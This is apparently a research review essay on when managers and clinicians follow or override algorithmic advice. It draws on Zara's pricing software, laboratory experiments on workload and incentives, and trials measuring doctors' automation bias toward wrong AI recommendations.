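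Both remedies still depend on the manager knowing how much her information matters. If the roadworks will reduce sales by 10 and she subtracts 40 from the forecast, her reason is sound but her adjustment is too large. She may also mistake an old habit for private information. A manager who has always cut prices on slow-selling skirts could tell herself that customers are tired of skirts, and she would not discover the mistake by reading a list of the software's inputs.

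### Freedom to change the forecast

Psychologists have long known that people refuse useful advice from simple formulas. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants judged from report cards whether students had won honours. The researchers gave them a rule that was right 70% of the time and told some of them that most people could not do better. Most participants departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback on their answers.

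Researchers now call such behaviour *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the idea well known in 2015. In their experiments, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it make smaller mistakes than humans.

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 participants predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The participants knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making any predictions, they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their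 own.

Some participants who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Others could replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts, or adjust every forecast by a limited amount. In the second study, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and in the third they predicted test scores again. The table gives the share of participants who chose the model.

| | No changes allowed | Could replace 10 forecasts | Could adjust every forecast slightly |
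|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (288 participants) | 32% | 73% | 76% |
| Study 2 (1,040 participants) | 47% | 77% | 75% |
| Study 3 (816 participants) | 47% | not tested | 70% |

How far people could adjust the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose the model. In the third study, 71% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose it when the limit was 2. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by an average of 1.3.

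In most conditions, people who could change the model's forecasts also predicted more accurately than people who could not, because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved the forecasts. The exception was the group in the second study that could change ten forecasts by any amount. More of its members chose the model than in the group that could change nothing, but the group as a whole was no more accurate. Some careless forecasters in the group rejected the model, and some people who accepted it replaced its forecasts with much worse ones.

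A fourth study looked at people who had already worked with the model. Those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again. Limiting adjustments led to better performance over time than allowing unlimited ones.

Zara's managers could already override every recommendation by any amount the pricing rules allowed, and often did, so this result does not imply that Zara should have given them more control. The finding that people accepted tight limits on their changes is more relevant to Zara. It might have let managers move one step from the recommended price without explanation and required approval for larger changes, although managers who are used to complete freedom may resent a limit more than participants who never had it.

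A limit on adjustments is also less attractive when people have important information that the model lacks. In the test-score task, the model and the participants had the same facts, so there was little reason to expect large changes to help. But if a shop is about to lose 40% of its customers to roadworks, a rule that allows only a 2% adjustment would do real harm.

Letting people make small changes to advice can also increase their use of it while reducing their measured adherence. A participant who chooses the model and moves every forecast by one percentile has an adherence rate of zero, although she has followed the model far more closely than someone who copies half of its forecasts and invents the rest.

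### Distrust of the algorithm or confidence in oneself

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They also point out that others have misread the influential work on algorithm aversion, which tested how seeing an algorithm make a mistake affects people's willingness to choose it, not how often people use algorithms in general. The two findings are compatible, since someone could prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after a bad forecast, as managers did with one group of clothes in Zara's Irish trial.

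Experts may differ from other people in that they tend to reject advice from algorithms and humans alike. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) cites Logg and colleagues' work among the evidence for this. An experienced manager who ignores pricing software might therefore also ignore a consultant, in which case making the software seem more human would not help.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar explanation in a study of people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions. The participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of managers, a screen that shows a manager how accurate her own forecasts have been might be more useful than one that advertises how good the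 software is.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues asked 32 psychology students whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. In another, they asked 55 students whether X-ray images showed cancer. Some items were easy and others very hard. The students had help from an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. In these experiments and two later ones, people relied on the algorithm more for hard items than for easy ones.

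That is the best way to use such an algorithm. The typical participant was right about 95% of the time on easy items and 52% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, different strategies would give these results:

| Strategy | Easy items right | Hard items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the algorithm | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only on hard items | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

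People who always follow the algorithm get the worst results, even though their adherence is highest. Training and feedback on their own accuracy helped people rely on the algorithm more, but also encouraged them to test its recommendations. This suggests people can learn when to take advice if they can compare its accuracy with their own. The task made this comparison unusually easy, however, because anyone can see when a cloud of dots is hard to read. A manager may feel equally sure about a price she understands and one she doesn't, and she never finds out what another price would have earned.

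Improving the display may help less if software can take over the decisions it handles best. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to have people decide the uncertain cases with its prediction shown. Under that division, showing the prediction added almost nothing. Researchers can verify the answers in fact-checking, so it is easier to tell whether the AI's confidence is justified than it would be for clearance prices.

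### A different screen for Zara

The second change to Zara's screen, which put last year's Y beside the current one, concerned the goal. The newsvendor experiments support the idea that emphasizing a particular cost can change decisions, but they give little reason to expect the effect to last through hundreds of pricing decisions or to improve the decision for every product. Zara's result is more encouraging about whether the effect lasts, since franchise managers followed more advice throughout entire sale periods.

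The new figures did not show managers which information about a product the software had already used. A manager who fully accepted the goal of maximising revenue could still have lowered a price because of poor sales that the forecast already included. The experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues are better evidence on that mistake, and they measured accuracy directly, which Zara could not do. They do not show whether adherence would rise. A list of inputs could reduce adherence among managers with a lot of private information and increase it among those with none, and both changes would benefit the firm.

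Zara could have combined the two approaches by letting managers correct the forecast instead of the price. In the earlier example, a store has 900 skirts and five weeks left in the sale. The software forecasts sales of 150 a week at €20 or 300 a week at €15, and its plan keeps the higher price until the last week. The manager learns that a rival has opened next door and expects to lose a third of her customers at either price. She enters that, and the forecast falls to 100 a week at €20 or 200 at €15.

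The best plan is now to keep the price at €20 for one week and then cut it to €15, which sells all 900 skirts for €14,000. Under the old rule, she would have seen nine weeks of stock and cut the price immediately, bringing in €13,500. Her information justifies an earlier markdown, but not an immediate one. There would also be a record of what she expected, so Zara could check later whether the rival really took a third of her customers.

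## Laboratory experiments on workload

A manager with 200 prices to set may not have time to correct a forecast. She might fall back on an old rule that takes little thought, and so override the software more often, or she might leave the decision to the software and override it less often. At Zara, the own-store managers' decisions fit the first prediction, while the franchise managers' decisions weakly fit the second. The main laboratory experiment on the subject supports the second prediction, but its participants had no old rule to fall back on.

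### Attention as a cost

According to the theory of *rational inattention*, a person decides how closely to look at a problem by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the time and effort of looking. She checks less when time and effort are harder to spare, as they are under time pressure or when she has many other decisions to make.

In the standard mathematical version, the cost depends on how much the person reduces her uncertainty. If there are two options and one of them is right, her best strategy is to keep looking until she reaches a certain level of confidence:

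confidence at which she stops = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−benefit of being right ÷ cost of attention))

If the benefit is three times the cost, she stops when she is about 95% sure. If she gets busier and the benefit is only 1.1 times the cost, she stops at 75%. If she is already that sure before she starts, she doesn't look at all.

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses rational inattention to model a person with limited attention who gets information from a machine. The information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and getting it takes her no mental effort. In the model, it always improves her overall accuracy, but it can also make her work harder and commit more errors of a particular kind.

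An invented example shows how this can happen. A manager must decide whether to mark down each of 400 categories. A markdown is right only if there is too much stock and customers would respond to a lower price. Half of the categories have too much stock, and customers would respond in 40% of those, so 80 categories need a markdown. The software can identify exactly which categories have too much stock, but only the manager can find out how customers would respond. She is busy and stops looking when she is 75% sure.

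Without the software, she knows that only one category in five needs a markdown. She is therefore already 80% sure that any given category should keep its price, so she leaves them all alone. With the software, she can safely ignore the 200 categories without too much stock. For the other 200, she is only 60% sure that the price should stay the same, so it is now worth looking into them until she is 75% sure. By the theory, her results are:

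| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Categories she looks into | 0 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 320 | 350 |
| Needed markdowns she misses | 80 | 35 |
| Unnecessary markdowns | 0 | 15 |

The software has made her more accurate, but it has also added to her work and led to 15 markdowns that she would not otherwise have made. If she had more time and stopped at 95%, she would look into all 400 categories without the software, and using it would reduce her total effort by about a fifth. Boyacı and colleagues likewise find that accurate advice increases effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

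This is consistent with busy people checking less. With the software, the busy manager checks more than she would if she were equally busy without it, but much less than she would if she had more time.

The machine in the model may give incomplete information, but what it gives is always accurate, so nobody can follow wrong advice. The model therefore can't predict whether pressure makes people accept bad recommendations, which is the most important danger in practice.

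### Recommending jokes to a queue

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, used a simulated service job to test how workload affects the use of advice. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports a sample of roughly 400 participants. ReUp Education, a company whose coaches use algorithms when advising students, inspired the setting.

Each participant recommended jokes to simulated customers, one at a time. The screen showed the customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and the participant chose one of eight other jokes that the customer might like. The algorithm used the same four ratings and a database of other people's ratings. Participants who had the algorithm clicked a button to see its choice. The click also selected that joke, so following the advice took only one more click, but participants could pick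 another joke before submitting.

Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes each. They earned money for jokes that customers liked and for serving customers quickly, with time measured from each customer's arrival. According to Snyder and colleagues' instructions, serving a customer in 23.5 seconds with a joke she rated 6.5 earned 16 cents. Participants earned nothing for customers still in line at the end of a round.

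In the high-load version, customers arrived at random intervals, at an average rate of 7.5 per minute, or one every 8 seconds. A participant who takes 10 seconds per customer will serve 30 in a round while 37 or 38 arrive, and the last one she serves will have been there for about a minute. Every second she spends on one customer also delays everyone behind him. Participants can see the effect of taking longer to think immediately, because the growing line appears on the screen.

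Snyder and colleagues compared high and low load, and a superior algorithm, an inferior one and none. Their main results were:

- Participants used the advice more when the load was high and when the algorithm was better.
- Those with the superior algorithm recommended better jokes than those with no algorithm. Those with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse than those with none.
- Having an algorithm shortened the time customers spent in the system only when the load was high and the algorithm was superior.

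The last result is surprising because participants in every condition could have earned more by working faster. Following advice saves little time if a person first thinks the problem through and then considers whether to trust the algorithm. The participants with a high load and the superior algorithm became faster because they spent less time on each customer when they used the advice, and in later rounds they increasingly accepted it by default.

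These results support the prediction that busy people hand decisions to the algorithm, but it is less clear whether busy people follow wrong advice more often. The slightly worse jokes from participants with the inferior algorithm suggest that some accepted its advice when their own choice would have been better. But this average does not show how often that happened or whether the longer queue made it more common.

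The high load may also have affected reliance partly through learning. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the research, Snyder and colleagues report that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, and that the effect of a high load grew over time. They attribute this growth to experience, because participants who served more customers had more opportunities to see how well the algorithm did. The screen showed the payoff from the most recent customer, so participants could quickly find out that the advice was good. A fairer test of pressure alone would let participants with a low load work until they had served as many customers as those with a high load.

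A manager setting clearance prices gets little of this feedback. If the effect of load in the experiment depended on participants learning that the algorithm was good, a heavy workload might increase her use of advice much less.

### Advice that feels quicker than it is

People also seem to misjudge how much time a machine will save them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long tasks would take them alone and with help, from AI for some participants and from another person for the rest. They then timed another 836 people doing the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The 24 tasks included naming ten Olympic medallists and summarising an article.

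People who made predictions about AI expected it to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task, but completion times with and without AI did not differ significantly overall. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easier ones. People's predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted.

Participants rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale when they used the AI. For one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, mostly because they had to read its long and confusing answers. A newer model might produce shorter and better answers, so the measured times may not apply to current systems. The difference between saving effort and saving time is less likely to depend on the model.

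This may help explain why Snyder and colleagues found that use of advice rose with load in conditions where the algorithm didn't speed up service. People under pressure may accept advice because it spares them effort, or because they expect it to save time, even when it doesn't. A firm that introduces a decision support system (DSS) to speed up its managers' work could therefore see adherence rise while the work takes just as long.

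Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Wahn and others as evidence that people hand more work to a tool when their memory is taxed or the task is difficult. Like the joke experiment, this suggests that load increases the use of help in general. Yu and colleagues removed incorrect responses before comparing times, so their own results do not show whether people accept more wrong answers.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports on a study that distinguishes *cognitive offloading*, using a tool to aid one's own reasoning, from *cognitive surrender*, adopting the tool's judgement as one's own. A manager who lets software forecast demand and then considers how roadworks might affect it is offloading, while one who confirms 200 prices without reading them has surrendered. Both managers might show the same adherence in a record of their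 decisions.

### Paying people to think

Following an adviser who is less accurate than oneself can be rational if thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. A person who wants the most reward for the least effort will follow an AI's advice if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

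Suppose a participant earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The AI is right 75% of the time, and she would be right 85% of the time if she worked out the answer herself. She would then earn 5.1 pence on average, 0.6 pence more than the 4.5 pence she would earn by following the AI. If the effort of working it out bothers her as much as losing half a penny, she should do it. If she is tired or rushed and the effort bothers her as much as losing a penny, she should follow the AI, even though she will make more mistakes.

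The formula directly links workload to over-reliance, unlike the model of Boyacı and colleagues. It also suggests that telling people how accurate the AI is will not fully solve the problem, since the person in the example already knows. Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. The bonus that exactly removes the bias equals the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which in the example is 1 penny ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2 pence.

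They tested the idea on 180 participants, who had five minutes to identify what was in 30 distorted images. That is 10 seconds per image. In ten of the images people and the AI were about equally good, in ten the AI was better, and in ten people were better. Everyone could see roughly how confident the AI was. The three groups had different pay:

| | Right answer from the AI | Right answer worked out alone |
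|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI confident | 3p | 3p |
| Targeted bonus, AI not confident | 3p | 9p |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI. This result is direct evidence about people following the AI when their own judgement would be better, rather than about their use of advice in general. The fixed bonus led some participants to put earning it ahead of answering correctly.

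The payments show why. If the AI is 90% likely to be right about an image and a participant guessing alone is only 50% likely, following the AI earns 2.7 pence on average under the fixed bonus, while guessing alone earns 3 pence. The participant therefore earns more by giving the answer less likely to be right. The targeted bonus isn't paid when the AI is confident, so guessing alone then earns only 1.5 pence on average.

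The experiment shows that people who were short of time thought more carefully when they could earn a bonus for it. It doesn't show that time pressure caused the over-reliance, because all three groups had the same time limit. The bonus would be hard to use for pricing, because a firm cannot tell which of a manager's overrides were right. If it paid for every override, it would probably get a lot of bad ones.

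### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

Advice can add to the workload, because a person has to compare each recommendation with her own view. Hospitals have a similar problem with large numbers of computer alerts. One possible remedy is an adviser that *abstains*, or gives no recommendation, on some decisions.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 participants who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds.

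For half of the participants, roughly, the AI gave no advice on two randomly selected decisions in the middle of the experiment. These participants had read that it would advise them only when it judged its input to be useful. The others got advice every time. Wolczynski and colleagues then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice:

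| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The 5-point fall among the others could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that fewer recommendations reduced the mental burden on people who felt competent, who otherwise had to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own opinions. People who felt less competent had more use for the advice, so going without it gave them no such relief.

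A simpler explanation is that the AI annoyed the people it always advised. On the two decisions where the selective AI abstained, this version recommended one of the good options whether or not that made sense for the participant. It could tell someone who had already picked a good option to switch to another that was no better. This may have frustrated people who considered themselves experts. They might also have been impressed by the promise that the selective AI would give advice only when it was useful. A third version that abstained just as often, but without the promise, would help separate these effects.

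The experiment measured acceptance of advice in general and could not have detected over-reliance, because all the advice was correct. Switching from one good option to the other counted as acceptance, even though the participant gained nothing by it. Wolczynski and colleagues report exploratory evidence that abstention also led self-described experts to accept more of the advice that improved their decisions. With a less reliable adviser, the same people might accept more bad advice too.

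Wolczynski and colleagues also found that self-described experts who always got advice became less willing to accept it as the experiment went on, although the advice was never wrong. Zara managers see far more than eight recommendations. If repeated comparison wears people down, it might be worth showing them only the recommendations that are likely to make a real difference to revenue.

### Why busy people might override more at Zara

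Participants in the joke experiment who had more customers followed the algorithm more, while own-store managers with more categories in a product group followed it less. These results seem to contradict each other. One interpretation is that load makes people stop thinking carefully in both cases, but what they do instead depends on the alternatives they have. Nobody has tested this directly, though Holstein and colleagues' formula shows how it could work if one of the options is an old rule.

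Suppose a right price is worth 6 points to a manager. Thinking carefully about it costs 0.3 points of effort when she has plenty of time and 1 point when she is busy. Using the old rule or accepting the software's price takes almost no effort. The values of her options, as she sees them, are:

| | Careful thought | Old rule | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price is right | 85% | 78% | 75% |
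| Value when she has time | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Value when she is busy | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The manager thinks the decision through when she has time, but when she is busy she uses the old rule and overrides the software wherever the two differ. A new employee who had never learned the rule could not fall back on it, and would follow the software when busy. The participants in the joke experiment were like the new employee, because they did not have years of practice at recommending jokes.

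The percentages are the manager's beliefs and may be wrong. If her rule is right only 60% of the time, she would do better to follow the software, but she can't easily find that out.

The two studies also measured different kinds of load. A participant in the joke experiment had to keep up with arriving customers, so a slow decision immediately cost her money. In the Zara study, load was the number of separate prices in a product group. A manager with one more category of skirts has a slightly longer list that week, but no queue forms while she considers it. Unlike faster arrivals, more categories may also make the prices harder to compare.

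Perhaps the most important difference is that a Zara manager could reduce her future work by overriding the software. If she merges two categories in the third week of a ten-week sale, she has one fewer price to set in each of the seven remaining weeks. The software chose prices based on revenue and did not account for the time she saved, so she might reasonably override it even if she believed its price was slightly better. In the joke experiment, rejecting the algorithm's joke did not shorten the queue, and accepting it was the quickest way to serve the next customer. Both groups may have been trying to save work, which meant overriding the advice at Zara and following it in the joke experiment.

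This interpretation fits the own-store managers better than the franchise managers, who also had the old rule and could merge categories. But the evidence for the franchise managers was weak and may only mean that following the advice left them with more categories.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the interpretation with a simulated clearance sale. They would set customers' demand themselves, so they would know the right price for every category, and would make the software's recommendation wrong in, say, one case in five. The experiment would then change three things independently:

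1. *Experience with an old rule.* Half of the participants first practise for several sales using only stock figures and the rule of cutting prices on slow sellers. The other half spend the same time learning about clothes and prices without any rule.
2. *The benefit of merging.* For half of each group, merging two categories leaves one fewer price to set every week. For the other half, the merged categories share a price tag but the participant must still confirm both prices.
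3. *The kind of load.* Every participant runs some sales at an easy pace with few categories, some at a fast pace with few categories, and some at an easy pace with many categories.

If the interpretation is right, a faster pace should increase adherence among people who haven't practised the old rule and reduce it among people who have. If people who practised the rule also follow more advice when rushed, the rule does not explain the difference between Zara and the laboratory. More categories should increase overriding most when merging saves work, and most of those overrides should be merges. If extra categories increase overriding equally whether or not merging saves work, the desire for a shorter list does not explain the increase.

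Because the right prices are known, the researchers could also count how many wrong recommendations people followed under each kind of load.

A firm could run a simpler version on real decisions by randomly giving some managers an extra product group to price for a few weeks. It could then test whether being busier changed how managers used the advice on the groups they already had, where they would still have the same prices to set. This would not show which overrides were mistakes, so the laboratory experiment would still be needed.

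## Experiments with doctors and other professionals advised by AI

Medical researchers can tell more easily than a retailer whether people were right to override advice. They write a case with a known diagnosis, attach wrong advice and count how many doctors follow it. They usually call over-reliance *automation bias*. Most of the patients are fictional, but the participants are professionals making the kind of decision they make at work.

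### An instruction or a description

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of biased advice affects how closely people follow it. In 2021, 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental-health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

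The men's race and religion varied at random, so the same summary described a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another. If participants called the police more often for African-American men, race had to be the reason. This let Adam and colleagues detect bad decisions without knowing the right response to any particular call.

About a fifth of the participants received no AI advice. The rest saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The biased version recommended the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on just 2,000 short sentences had produced this bias. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical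 help.

The table shows how several factors changed the odds of calling the police. A value of 1 means no effect. For example, if clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, a value of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation.

| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
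| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: model favours the police | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: model favours the police | – | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Only the values for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. Clinicians followed the biased model's instructions about as closely as those of the unbiased model, for which the last effect was 2.74. They apparently didn't notice anything wrong with the biased model, and they had little chance to in eight calls.

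Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. The wording clearly changed how closely people followed the model. It is less certain that the wording removed the racial gap, because the difference between the clinicians' figures of 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives stronger evidence that the wording reduced the gap for Muslim men.

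The biased flag did no harm because it had no measurable effect on anyone's decisions, but a flag that people ignore also doesn't help when it is right. The unbiased flag influenced clinicians somewhat (1.57), which suggests they may have used flags selectively, but the difference from 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. Non-experts paid little attention to either flag.

Describing a situation also works only as well as the reader's judgement. Participants without AI showed no bias, so leaving the decision to them was safe. Zara's old weekly report was a description too, and managers responded to it by cutting prices on slow stock. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, argues that descriptive systems aren't neutral, because the information they provide can favour certain goals. A report that leads with unsold stock is an example.

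GPT-2 is far less capable than current models, but this matters little for comparing the wordings, because GPT-2 only determined which short message appeared. A current chatbot would probably also give reasons, which neither wording in this experiment included.

### Wrong advice planted on purpose

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

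| Radiologists | Right grades with right suggestions | Right grades with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, but it helped considerably when they were wrong. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, more training also appeared to protect against the AI's influence, though the sample was very small.

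The drop was smaller in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They felt more confident with the software than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Their confidence was unrelated to whether the software was right.

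Training doctors to use AI does not prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

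Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set had no errors. If doctors given the flawed set did as well on those three cases as the other group, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, 23 points lower than the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected by the errors, the drop among those who consulted it was about 33 points.

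The trial shows that the course wasn't enough, but not whether it helped, because both groups had taken it. The groups were also small. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover, and their absence could have skewed the results if they left because they were doing badly.

None of these comparisons shows how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice. Accuracy is 23 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 8 of those points are harm from over-reliance on wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit of right advice over no advice.

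Studies that include a group without advice do find such harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Correct advice reportedly made a correct decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since the probability could rise tenfold only if professionals working alone were right at most 10% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

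A case-by-case warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which three of ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

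The trial tested both cues together, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. A good test score is a reason to trust every recommendation, and half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. The traffic light rating could help doctors tell which ones to trust, which a general warning to be careful could not do.

Using three models to check ChatGPT's answers may not work as well outside the trial. In the trial, the models only had to spot errors that people had inserted into the answers. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on much the same material may well make the same mistake and give the answer a green light.

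### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that an AI made itself. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, and cites what it finds. For the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta that newer models have since overtaken. 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

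Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. The table covers the decisions in which either the doctor or CORA was initially right, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

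Doctors usually gave up their own right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues regard this as the main safety risk. However, they didn't assign supportive citations at random, and the doctors themselves rated whether the citations supported the answer. Doctors who were already half convinced by a wrong answer might have been more willing to see support for it, even though they were told to judge the citations separately. The 35% is also based on only 23 decisions.

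Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most doctors saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. However, a few wrong answers also had convincing citations.

By the same counts, doctors lost more by refusing advice than by following it. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, but 61 times they kept a wrong answer when CORA was right. This also makes the 92% less impressive, because when no citation seemed supportive, doctors avoided 23 errors by resisting CORA but missed 33 corrections.

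The counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. If every doctor had taken the right side in each disagreement, they would have been right 94% of the time. The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to be more accurate than CORA alone.

Chanda and colleagues call abandoning a right answer the more dangerous kind of error. But a wrong diagnosis is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor got it from the software or rejected the software's correction. The distinction matters more for deciding who is responsible, or if the software's errors tend to involve more serious diseases.

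The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which doctors and lay people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on doctors. CORA's wrong answers might therefore have misled more doctors if the screen had shown them from the start, as Zara's screen does with prices. According to *AI Consilium*, though, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor.

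### Explanations and pauses matched to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to reduce under-reliance at some moments and over-reliance at others. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

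Doctors diagnosed synthetic patients by choosing among four conditions, with 20 doctors in each version of the experiment. Lay people with a university degree answered school science questions, with 30 in each version. The researchers simulated the AI to control how often it was right. It was right 71% of the time in most versions, but in one version for lay people only, it was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

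Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried several changes to the advice:

- *Trust below 5:* the AI added a few sentences in support of its answer. At these moments, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% and accuracy improved by 10% to 19%, depending on the task.
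- *Trust above 8:* the AI added a reason why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance then fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%.
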